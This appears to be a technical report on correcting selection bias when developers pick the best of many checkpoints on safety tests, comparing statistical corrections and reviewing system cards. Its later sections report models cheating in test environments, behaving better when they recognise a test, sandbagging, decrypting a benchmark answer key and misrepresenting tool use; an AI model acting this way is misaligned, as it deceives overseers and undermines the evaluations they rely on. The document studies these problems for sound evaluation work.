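The guarantee also assumes one published record for everyone. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a competitor has several accounts that each get their own feedback, the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company would face the same problem if its teams kept separate records on one held-out safety set and shared what they learned.

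### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' own solution, Thresholdout, also limits what the developer learns, but it can answer questions about every candidate, including those that don't beat the record. It needs two sets of items. The developer has full access to one, which could be the selection set, and can consult the held-out set only through the program. For each candidate:

1. The program compares the candidate's scores on the two sets.
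2. If they differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the program returns the selection score, and the developer learns little more than that the two scores agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget, B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any single held-out item would hardly change the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about the peculiarities of the held-out items, and a candidate built using the answers can't fit those peculiarities closely. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which suits safety tests because it can respond only when the selection score is too high.

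The guarantee covers m candidates at once. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth, as long as fewer than B candidates have selection scores that are off by more than τ/2. The number of held-out items has to be of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

So m, unlike B, can be very large. In the random-data experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

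The proven guarantee requires far more items than a typical safety test has, because the formula above omits large constants. With 20 candidates, B = 1, τ equal to two points and β = 0.05, the full theorem requires about 28 million held-out items. For 20 candidates fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy with about 8,400 items. Even using a new set of 8,400 for each candidate would take only 168,000. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

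Rogers and colleagues later derived another error limit for Thresholdout, but it is always larger than the threshold divided by √β. With a threshold of one point and β = 0.05, the limit is at least about 4.5 points, more than twice the bias in the 20-checkpoint example. When there are only a few release attempts, new items or strict pass/fail answers are more practical.

### How much harm reuse has done

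In practice, reusing test sets has inflated scores much less than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors repeatedly tested their models on a public test set, and a separate test set, used only once, decided the final result. If competitors had fitted their models to the public test set, their scores should have dropped on the final one. The paper found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

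ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, gave a similar result after years of heavy reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new images collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a larger margin. Their lead should have shrunk if it had come from fitting the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

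The size of the test set helps explain these results. Researchers usually report ImageNet accuracy on 50,000 images, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 0.19 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. This overestimate is even smaller when the models fail on the same images.

Kaggle also limits how often competitors can submit and how precisely it reports scores. Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality. They found that the ordinary ranking was already mostly accurate and that its differences from the Ladder's ranking were not statistically significant. When they simulated competitors who tried to exploit the feedback, the ordinary ranking quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder had only a small bias. The accuracy of ordinary rankings in real competitions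 therefore depends partly on whether competitors try to exploit the feedback.

Language-model developers often use far fewer test items and use software to search. The large gaps in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items suggest that the reassuring results do not hold for small test sets. Zhang and colleagues simulated developers who test equally good prompts on the same 500 items and report the best score. The reported score was too high by 1.5 points with three prompts and by 4.0 points with 50. A developer who tested 50 prompts outscored an equally good rival who tested three in 94% of comparisons.

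Zhang and colleagues found less bias with real models. They tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and then scored each final shortlist of six or ten prompts on more than 1,000 other questions. They estimated that the best score in a shortlist was only 0.22 points too high on average. This is probably an underestimate, for the same reason as with the ordinary bootstrap on public rankings. Even so, the bias would be small, as expected with so few prompts and so many questions.

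### Evaluating the selection procedure

A single split leaves half the items out of the choice and the other half out of the final score. Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, reduces this waste by splitting the same items many times. It works as follows:

1. The developer finishes tuning and freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. The developer takes a pool of items that tuning did not use and splits it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
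3. The scores on the first half give each candidate a weight, and the method averages the held-out scores using these weights.
4. The method repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.

A softmax rule makes each candidate's weight proportional to exp(score/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the top scorer.

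Zhang and colleagues use smooth weights because picking a single winner makes the uncertainty hard to calculate. When two candidates are nearly tied, changing one item can switch the winner and make the estimate jump. In their simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked the top scorer, and at least 93.7% of the time when it used softmax weights.

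To calculate the interval, SIREN works out how much each item contributes to the final estimate. An item affects the estimate directly when it is in the held-out half and through the weights when it is in the scoring half. The multiplier bootstrap subtracts the average contribution from each item's contribution, multiplies each difference by a random number from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the results. The spread of 2,000 such sums gives the interval, so SIREN doesn't need to repeat the tuning or run the models again.

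The MMLU-Pro experiments covered 176 combinations of model, subject, tuning method and tuning budget. The table shows the average size of the error, in percentage points, for SIREN and three simpler ways of reporting a result. The middle column gives each method's error against the expected score of SIREN's softmax rule, and the last column gives its error against the rule it uses.

| Reported result | Difference from the softmax rule's score | Error for the method's own rule |
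|---|---|---|
| Top score on all items | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Top scorer from one split, scored on the other half | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Most of SIREN's large apparent advantage in accuracy in the middle column comes from the rule. Zhang and colleagues set T to 1 and measured scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. In a shortlist of ten where one prompt scores ten points (0.1) higher than the others, the best prompt gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. SIREN's estimate is then close to the shortlist's average score, and the top prompt can score above it without any luck.

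The rule used to judge the methods also affects the practical conclusion about whether tuning beat the default prompt. Under the softmax rule, the top score was right in 109 of the 176 cases and SIREN in 167. When Zhang and colleagues judged each method by its own rule, both methods were right in 165 cases. The softmax rule picks almost at random from the shortlist, so whether its pick beats the default matters little to a developer who plans to use only the best prompt.

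Even with a lower temperature, SIREN would evaluate the selection procedure rather than a particular candidate, because different candidates can lead in different splits and the final figure averages over all of them. This figure is useful for comparing two tuning tools, or for a developer who will repeat the same selection with every update, but it does not measure the safety of the checkpoint that the developer is about to release.

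In the pool of 20 checkpoints with a one-point spread, the three quantities differ. SIREN with T = 1 would give about 95.0%, the pool average. Picking the top scorer in each of many half-and-half splits would give about 96.0%, the average true safety of a winner chosen on 200 items. A winner chosen on all 400 items has an average true safety of 96.3%, but any particular winner may be a point better or worse, and only testing it on new items can show which.

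## Corrections that use more than the number of candidates

A developer with no new test items still has the 8,000 results from the original test. These show how far the winner leads and how often the checkpoints fail on the same items. The maximal inequality does not use this information, but several statistical methods use it to set a lower limit on the winner's true safety. Most of these methods need stronger assumptions than the inequality does.

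Two versions of the 20-checkpoint pool show how the methods differ. In both, the winner passes 388 of 400 items (97.0%). In the first, a near tie, the runner-up passes 387 (96.75%) and the others score at least 92%. In the second, which has a clear leader, the runner-up passes 372 (93.0%) and the others score at least 90%. For simplicity, the noise is normal and independent, with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.09 points for every checkpoint. Each method is meant to give a lower limit that exceeds the winner's true safety at most 5% of the time. Without correction, the limit would be 1.645σ below the score, or 95.2%, in both versions.

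### Simultaneous intervals

The earlier 95% margin of 3.77 points is an example of simultaneous inference. It covers all 20 checkpoints at once, so it covers the winner under any selection rule. This margin puts the winner's lower limit at 93.2%.

The Bonferroni correction also uses the union bound, but it replaces the sub-Gaussian tail limit with a more accurate limit for a single score. It divides the 5% error equally among the checkpoints, so each checkpoint's limit may fail 0.25% of the time. For normal noise, the margin is 2.81σ, or 3.06 points, and the lower limit is 93.9%. An exact calculation from the pass and fail counts gives 93.7%. Neither limit requires the checkpoints' scores to be independent.

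A bootstrap of the maximum can reduce the margin when checkpoints fail on the same items:

1. Draw 400 items at random from the original 400, with replacement, and keep all 20 checkpoints' results on each.
2. Subtract each checkpoint's original score from its score on the drawn items.
3. Record the largest of the 20 differences.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The margin is the value that 95% of the recorded differences stay below.

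*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) uses a similar simulation but draws the errors from a normal distribution with the estimated variances and covariances. For 20 independent checkpoints, the margin is 3.05 points, barely smaller than Bonferroni's. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the margin falls to about 2.57 points, which raises the limit in the near tie to 94.4%.

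This calculation measures each checkpoint's error from that checkpoint's own score, so ties do not distort it as they distort the m-out-of-N bootstrap used on public rankings. The guarantee is only approximate, because resampling can't reproduce the noise well when there are few failures.

When errors are independent, these margins are the same whether the winner leads clearly or barely. A clear leader therefore gets a margin that accounts for 19 other candidates, even though they had little chance of winning.

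### Conditioning on the winner

Conditional inference offers a stronger guarantee than a simultaneous limit. For each checkpoint, the conditional lower limit is correct in 95% of the tests that checkpoint wins. A simultaneous limit is correct 95% of the time on average over all winners, but may do worse for a checkpoint that wins only when it is very lucky.

With independent noise, the calculation needs only the winner's score x and the runner-up's score R. The checkpoint could not have won with a score below R, so its score follows a normal distribution around its true safety μ, with everything below R cut off. For any possible μ, the chance of a score at least as high as x is

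P(score ≥ x | score ≥ R) = Q((x − μ)/σ) / Q((R − μ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The lower limit is the value of μ that makes this chance 5%. The value that makes it 50% is a median-unbiased estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low.

When one checkpoint is clearly ahead, the cut-off has little effect. A checkpoint that is truly safe on 95.2% of items would nearly always score above 93%, so the denominator is close to one, and the correction leaves the lower limit at 95.2% and the estimate at 97.0%. In the near tie, the correction lowers the estimate to 93.9% and the lower limit to 82.7%.

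The limit falls so far because a narrow win is just what a much worse checkpoint would produce. Such a checkpoint would rarely beat 96.75%, but when it did, it would usually do so by very little, because the normal tail drops off steeply. The calculation takes the win as given, so it cannot use the fact that the win was unlikely as evidence against a low μ. For μ far below R, the chance is roughly exp(−(x − R)(R − μ)/σ²). Setting this to 5% gives

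R − μ ≈ σ² ln 20 / (x − R)

which is about 14 points for a lead of 0.25 points. Halving the lead roughly doubles the distance. In *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), the authors cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that conditional intervals have infinite expected length in common selection problems. Near ties are also frequent. In a pool of 20 equally safe checkpoints, the top two scores are only half a point apart on average.

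Testing all the candidates on the same items helps a great deal because it correlates their scores. When all the scores have the same variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the general formula from Andrews and colleagues reduces to multiplying the lead by 1/(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, a lead of 0.25 points counts as 1.25 points, and the lower limit in the near tie rises from 82.7% to 93.9%.

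The method requires approximately normal noise, good estimates of the variances and covariances, and an exact description of how the developer chose among the candidates. Its standard version covers picking the highest score, including the highest weighted average of several scores, but not picking the safest checkpoint among those that refuse few harmless requests. Simultaneous limits remain valid under that rule.

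Despite its drawbacks, the conditional guarantee suits a developer who publishes a score only when a checkpoint passes the release bar. The bar acts like another candidate with a fixed score. With a bar of 96%, the clear leader's cut-off rises from 93% to 96%, and its lower limit drops from 95.2% to 93.3%. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) stresses that even simultaneous intervals give no guarantee for the particular winners selected.

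### The hybrid method

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method unless there is a specific need for the conditional guarantee. It uses a simultaneous limit to stop the conditional one from falling too far. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a version for lower limits with independent normal scores:

1. Reserve a small part of the 5% error, such as 0.5%, and find the simultaneous margin for that error. For 20 checkpoints it is 3.79 points.
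2. Repeat the conditional calculation with a second cut-off. The winner's score must be above R, but no more than 3.79 points above its true safety.
3. Replace the 5% in the conditional calculation with 4.52%, so that the total error, including the reserved part, is at most 5%.

The lower limit is never more than 3.79 points below the score. In the near tie, it is 93.2%, far above the 82.7% from conditional inference but below Bonferroni's 93.9%. With a clear leader, it is 95.1%, almost the same as with no correction. The assumptions about noise and the selection rule are the same as for conditional inference, but the guarantee holds only on average over all winners.

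Andrews and colleagues applied these methods to JOBSTART, a trial of job training at 13 sites. One site, in San Jose, had raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, far more than any other. The conditional and hybrid estimates differed from the ordinary estimate by at most $3, and their intervals were within about 4% of the ordinary interval's length. The simultaneous interval was over 47% longer than the ordinary one. The trial's original report omitted the standard errors for single sites, so Andrews and colleagues reconstructed them.

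A later study repeated the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, where earnings fell by $1,135 on average. To see whether the winner's curse could explain this, Andrews and colleagues calculated the range of results a repeat study should produce if the programme's true effect had not changed. Even after correcting for selection, that range contained only gains, so the winner's curse was an unlikely explanation.

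The same calculation can help a developer interpret a disappointing retest. For the clear leader, a score on 400 new items should fall below about 94% only 2.5% of the time. A lower score would be evidence of another cause, such as harder items or a change to the system.

The choice of method mattered much more when there were close competitors. Andrews and colleagues also studied the selection of neighbourhoods with good prospects for children, using data from 50 US regions. The average 95% interval for the selected neighbourhoods' advantage was 1.13 percentile points wide without a correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with conditional inference. Shrinkage with a normal prior produced 95% intervals that contained the simulated truth only between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region.

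### Correcting only for plausible winners

Locally simultaneous inference applies a simultaneous correction only to candidates that could plausibly have been chosen. The developer first uses a small part, ν, of the allowed 5% error to list these candidates, then corrects for that list using the remaining 5% − ν.

The guarantee holds even though the list depends on the scores. Let q be a margin such that, except with probability ν, every checkpoint's score is within q of its true safety. When this holds, only checkpoints whose true safety is within 2q of the safest one's can win. This set is fixed in advance, though the developer doesn't know which checkpoints are in it. Every checkpoint in the set scores within 4q of the winner, so a list of all checkpoints with scores that close to the winner's contains the whole set. Correcting for the list therefore covers every checkpoint that could have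 won.

With ν = 0.5%, q is about 4 points, so a checkpoint stays on the list unless it trails the winner by more than 16 points. All 20 checkpoints stay on the list in both versions of the example, and the limit stays at 93.9%. If the other 19 dropped off, the winner's limit would rise to about 95.2%. The method works with shared items and non-normal noise, provided the developer has valid limits for single scores. The hybrid method may be preferable when its assumptions also hold, because locally simultaneous intervals were wider on average than hybrid ones in every setting simulated in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024).

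Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, avoid splitting the error in advance. Their zoom correction concentrates the error on the strongest candidates and spends very little on weak ones. A simplified version finds the lower limit as follows:

1. Calculate the two-sided Bonferroni margin, r, for all N candidates.
2. Look at the lowest scorer. If it trails the winner by no more than 4r, stop and subtract r from the winner's score.
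3. Otherwise, let g be the distance by which it trails. Set aside an error equal to the chance that one score is off by more than (g − r)/3, and remove this candidate.
4. Recalculate r for the remaining candidates, using the remaining error, and return to step 2.

For 20 checkpoints, r starts at 3.29 points, so a checkpoint must trail by more than 13.2 points before it can be discounted in the correction. One that trails by 15 points accounts for an error probability of only 0.03%, compared with 0.25% under Bonferroni. No checkpoint trails far enough for this in either version of the example, so the zoom correction gives the same interval as a two-sided Bonferroni correction, with a lower end of 93.7%. If all 19 rivals trailed by 20 points with the same noise, the lower end would be 94.9%, the same as for an uncorrected two-sided interval.

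Like the hybrid method, the zoom correction holds on average over all winners, but it allows any dependence between candidates and needs only a limit on the noise in each score. This made it suitable for Chatbot Arena, where every vote affects two models' scores. The same calculation gives a list that contains the truly best model with a chosen probability. At 90%, the list contained one model when based on the site's strength scores and six when based on win rates, compared with two and nine under a full union bound.

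In Zrnic and Fithian's simulations, the hybrid method was usually about as precise as the zoom correction, but it became more conservative when there were many candidates. They suggest using the zoom correction for the hybrid method's first step and credit the idea to Andrews.

### The two versions compared

The table gives the lower limit on the winner's true safety. All the limits are one-sided except the zoom correction's, because its published guarantee is two-sided.

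| Method | Near tie | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Simple bound, using only N and σ | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Bonferroni with normal noise | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Conditional inference | 82.7% | 95.2% |
| Hybrid method | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Locally simultaneous inference | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Zoom correction | 93.7% | 93.7% |

In the near tie, no method improves on Bonferroni unless it uses the correlation between checkpoints. With a clear leader, the conditional and hybrid methods remove nearly all of the correction, while the other two adaptive methods remove none of it. A lead of four points is 3.7 standard errors, which makes the runner-up unlikely to win, but the other two methods start to leave a rival out of the correction only when it trails by 13 to 16 points.

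The developer should choose the method before seeing the scores. Calculating a limit with each method and reporting the highest would be another round of selection, and the reported limit could be wrong more than 5% of the time.

### A hurdle from finance

Investment researchers face the same problem when they test many trading strategies on past prices and present the best one. They often rate a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects this ratio for the number of strategies tried and for returns that are not normally distributed.

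An ordinary test checks whether the winning strategy's ratio is convincingly above zero. The deflated version replaces zero with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

hurdle = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here V is the variance of the ratios across the strategies tried, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 20 strategies, the bracketed term is 1.90, which is close to the exact average maximum of 20 standard normal draws (1.87) and well below the maximal inequality's bound of 2.45. The deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability, calculated by applying Φ to the winner's lead over the hurdle, measured in standard errors that allow for skewed and heavy-tailed returns.

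For a release decision, the natural replacement for a worthless strategy is a checkpoint at the release bar. With a bar of 96%, σ is 0.98 points and the hurdle is 97.9%, the score that the best of 20 such checkpoints would be expected to reach by luck. A winner at 97.0% falls short of it.

Two details transfer less well. If the checkpoints really differ in safety, V includes those differences and makes the hurdle too high, so the developer should use the noise variance σ² instead. The final probability is also calculated as if the winner's score varied around the hurdle as much as a single score does, but the best of 20 scores varies only about half as much. Requiring a probability of 95% would mean requiring a score of 99.5%, which the best of 20 checkpoints at the bar would reach only about 0.4% of the time, not the intended 5%. The simultaneous margin achieves 5% with a required score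 of 98.7%.

In finance, the hardest part of applying these corrections is learning N, the number of trials. According to CAIA, an association for investment professionals, virtually all backtests (tests of strategies on past data) omit it. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd still list the failure to adjust for multiple testing among five common errors, and their later article, *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026), proposes a new reporting standard.

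With the simple bound, an outsider can guard against undisclosed trials by assuming a larger number of candidates. Assuming 200 checkpoints instead of 20 raises the 95% margin only from 3.77 to 4.44 points.

Corrections that use the candidates' scores are more vulnerable to unreported candidates than those that use only the number of candidates, because they also need the missing scores. If the developer with a clear leader also tested a checkpoint that scored 96.75% but left it out of the report, the conditional limit should be 82.7% instead of 95.2%, and readers couldn't detect the error from the published scores.

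### When the simple bound is enough

In the example, the limit is 93.2% with the simple bound and 95.2% with no correction, so the choice of method matters only if the release bar is between those two values. If the bar is 93% or lower, the winner passes even with the simple bound. If the bar is 96%, the winner fails even without a correction, so none of these methods can justify a release.

Within that range, a Bonferroni correction with exact pass and fail counts is the easiest improvement because it needs no information about the other checkpoints' scores. Item-by-item results can raise the limit further if the checkpoints fail on the same items. The hybrid method is worth its extra assumptions mainly when one checkpoint is likely to lead by several standard errors and the developer can account for every checkpoint tested.

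## What developers report and what a release decision needs

Most of these corrections depend on facts that outsiders can learn only from the developer, such as how many candidates it tested and how it chose among them. Developers publish some of this information in system cards. Even a complete account would not correct other errors, such as those that arise when a model behaves differently in a test than in real use.

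### Which version the scores describe

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes tests of several snapshots, Anthropic's word for checkpoints. They included snapshots with broad safety training, "helpful-only" snapshots without safeguards, and the final release candidate. The helpful-only snapshots show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Unless otherwise specified, the card's scores are for the final snapshot, the publicly available version.

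Anthropic describes the number of snapshots of each kind in this process only as "multiple", which implies at least five versions, including the release candidate. The helpful-only snapshots were never candidates for release, so a safety correction counts at least three candidates. On a test like the one in the 20-checkpoint example, the bound for three candidates is 1.6 points.

The final snapshot may simply be the one that existed when training ended. If Anthropic would have released it whatever the earlier snapshots scored, there was no selection, so there is no winner's curse to correct for, however many snapshots it tested. The curse does apply if Anthropic preferred the final snapshot because of its safety scores. The description fits both cases, so readers can't tell from it which is true.

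Developers do sometimes report counts for a single test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the card on a search for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from two partially trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and another variant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, also scores final snapshots by default. It shows that Anthropic will release a model that does worse than its predecessors on some safety tests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and an automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in it than in Opus 5. These comparisons are between products, so they don't show how Anthropic chooses among snapshots of one product.

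The same card shows why a "version" has to include the model's instructions as well as its weights. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where it receives safety instructions before each conversation, so a score measured without those instructions applies to a different candidate.

The default is probably unchanged in the newer Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the card's opening section. But outside tests may describe an earlier version. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its observations of Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but they date from September 23 and describe a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". In June, METR (2026) compared Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, on 38 difficult software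 tasks. Some of the difference could come from training the predecessor received after that checkpoint. xAI tested a near-final checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast, an older model, according to its card.

Safety scores from an earlier version can overstate or understate the released model's safety, because later training may make the model safer or less safe. Neither a larger test of the earlier version nor a correction for selection would reduce this error.

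### The highest score as a measure of danger

Anthropic found that some Opus 4.6 snapshots did better on tests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work. It therefore included every snapshot's scores in its assessment, and many of the dangerous-capability results in the card come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Deliberately choosing the highest score biases these results upward, which is the cautious direction when assessing danger.

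The highest score among the snapshots is at least as high as the released snapshot's score. If the developer didn't use these scores to choose which snapshot to release, the released snapshot's score is right on average. The highest score therefore doesn't understate the released model's ability on average, and usually overstates it.

Suppose 20 snapshots can each complete 30% of a large pool of hazardous tasks, and the developer tests each on 100 of them. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the highest score averages about 39%. If the developer adds safeguards whenever a score reaches 35%, a single snapshot would trigger them 16% of the time, and the highest of 20 scores would trigger them about 97% of the time. These false alarms cost money and may delay a release or make the product refuse more harmless requests. With a safety score, the same upward error makes the model look safer than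 it is, so the error leads to an unsafe release instead.

The equivalent caution for safety would be to report the lowest safety score of any snapshot. In the 20-checkpoint example, the lowest score averages 93.0%, two points below the true value. But when snapshots differ in actual safety, the lowest score mostly reflects the least safe one, which the developer does not intend to release.

Reporting the highest score also makes it harder to compare generations of models. If a developer tests three snapshots of one model and 20 of the next, the highest score on the hazardous tasks would rise from about 34% to 39% on average, even if ability stayed at 30%. Reporting the highest score also guards only against underestimates caused by noise and differences between snapshots. If weak prompting or sandbagging lowers every score, the highest one may still be too low.

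### Forecasts that OpenAI checked against real use

A system card's safety scores are rarely forecasts that anyone can check, because the test items differ from what users ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method that does produce such forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

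1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use a grading model to count how often the responses show each kind of undesired behaviour. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations.

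The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts include a software change OpenAI made after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

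OpenAI's older method uses "challenging prompts", real requests that had previously led models to misbehave. These requests are unusually difficult, so failure rates on them don't directly show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), while challenging prompts did so in seven. Across all the tracked behaviours, including some that challenging prompts don't cover, the simulation's figure was 84%.

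The exact rates were harder to forecast, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's (p = 0.66). They were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Behaviours that change this much matter most for a release decision.

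To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from its own release and one from the release of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Comparison | Error it measures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Differences between the test environment and the real one |
| GPT-5.4 on replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, against GPT-5.4 on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations | Changes in what users ask and how conversations develop |
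| GPT-5.4 on replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | The whole forecast error |

When the errors are expressed as ratios, those in the top two rows multiply to give the error in the last row, and they can partly cancel. A perfect test environment would still have left errors of up to a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that serves users. OpenAI has since fixed that difference.

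Both errors are separate from selection bias. They would remain even if OpenAI had only one candidate and replayed an unlimited number of conversations, and either can make a forecast too high or too low. Selection bias would add a further error if OpenAI simulated several candidates and released the one with the lowest forecast.

Suppose 20 candidates all misbehave in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and the developer replays a separate set of 100,000 conversations with each. The lowest forecast would average 4.6 per 100,000, less than half the true rate. With a million conversations each, it would average about 8.2. Large simulations make selection bias small compared with the other errors when the behaviour is common, but for rare behaviours it can be as large as a typical forecast error.

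The method does not work for very rare behaviours. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

A forecast can also match the rates measured after release when both are wrong. The same grading model labels the responses before and after release, so both figures leave out any kind of harm that it always misses. The real rate also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the typical behaviour varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt during that period explain some of the variation.

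### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Replayed conversations reduce this problem because they look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared three signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2.

| Sign of recognition | Real use | Replayed conversations | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
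| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning discusses how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The top row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show that recognition changed its behaviour. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested both models in one environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line in the prompt explaining that the environment is part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

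Fable 5.2 looks almost eight times as honest as its predecessor with the line, and 1.7 times as honest without it. On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, but peralice's impression from other tasks was that the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work.

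If candidates differ in how well they recognise tests, choosing the top scorer favours the ones that recognise them best, just as it favours those that a judge scores too leniently. A fresh held-out set won't reveal this error if its items also look like tests, because the original and fresh scores would then agree and both would be too high.

According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the Mythos 5.2 card reports that readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema argues, a release decision also needs the size and direction of this awareness's effect on behaviour, which the card hardly estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

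Recognizing a test can also distort a model's ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking while searching the web for answers, then decrypted the answer key. The effect on the total score was small. When better detection found three more unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

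### What a release report should state

A developer could make its safety score much easier to interpret with a short table. The one below uses the 20-checkpoint example, with a typical result for the fresh test.

| Entry | 20-checkpoint example |
|---|---|
| Candidates (N) | 20, including any that the developer scored and dropped |
| Test items per candidate (n) | 400 independent items, one answer each, a separate set for each candidate |
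| Noise (σ) and its source | 1.09 points, from √(p(1 − p)/n) with p = 95%, the average of all 20 scores |
| Selection rule | Highest safety score, with no other criterion |
| Winner's raw score | 97.0% (388 of 400) |
| Corrected score | 94.3% after subtracting the bound on average optimism; 95% lower limit 93.2% |
| Fresh score | 95.0% (380 of 400 new items), standard error 1.09 points |
| Retests | One, on the winner only |
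| Release bar | 96%; one fresh test would need a score of 98.4% for a 5% error rate |
| Decision | No release |

The fresh score and the number of retests are the most valuable entries. Readers need both because retesting until a candidate passes makes a fresh score misleading. Without a fresh score, readers need N, σ and the selection rule to correct the raw score.

The source of σ should have its own entry because a figure in points doesn't show which kinds of noise it includes. The entry for n should list items and repeated answers separately. Anthropic, for example, ran each snapshot of Opus 4.6 several times on tests of autonomous work.

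If the developer publishes all 20 scores or the item-by-item results, outsiders can apply the more precise corrections that use the runner-up's score or the correlation between candidates. If the test items must stay secret, the developer can still publish a table of passes and failures without the text of the items.

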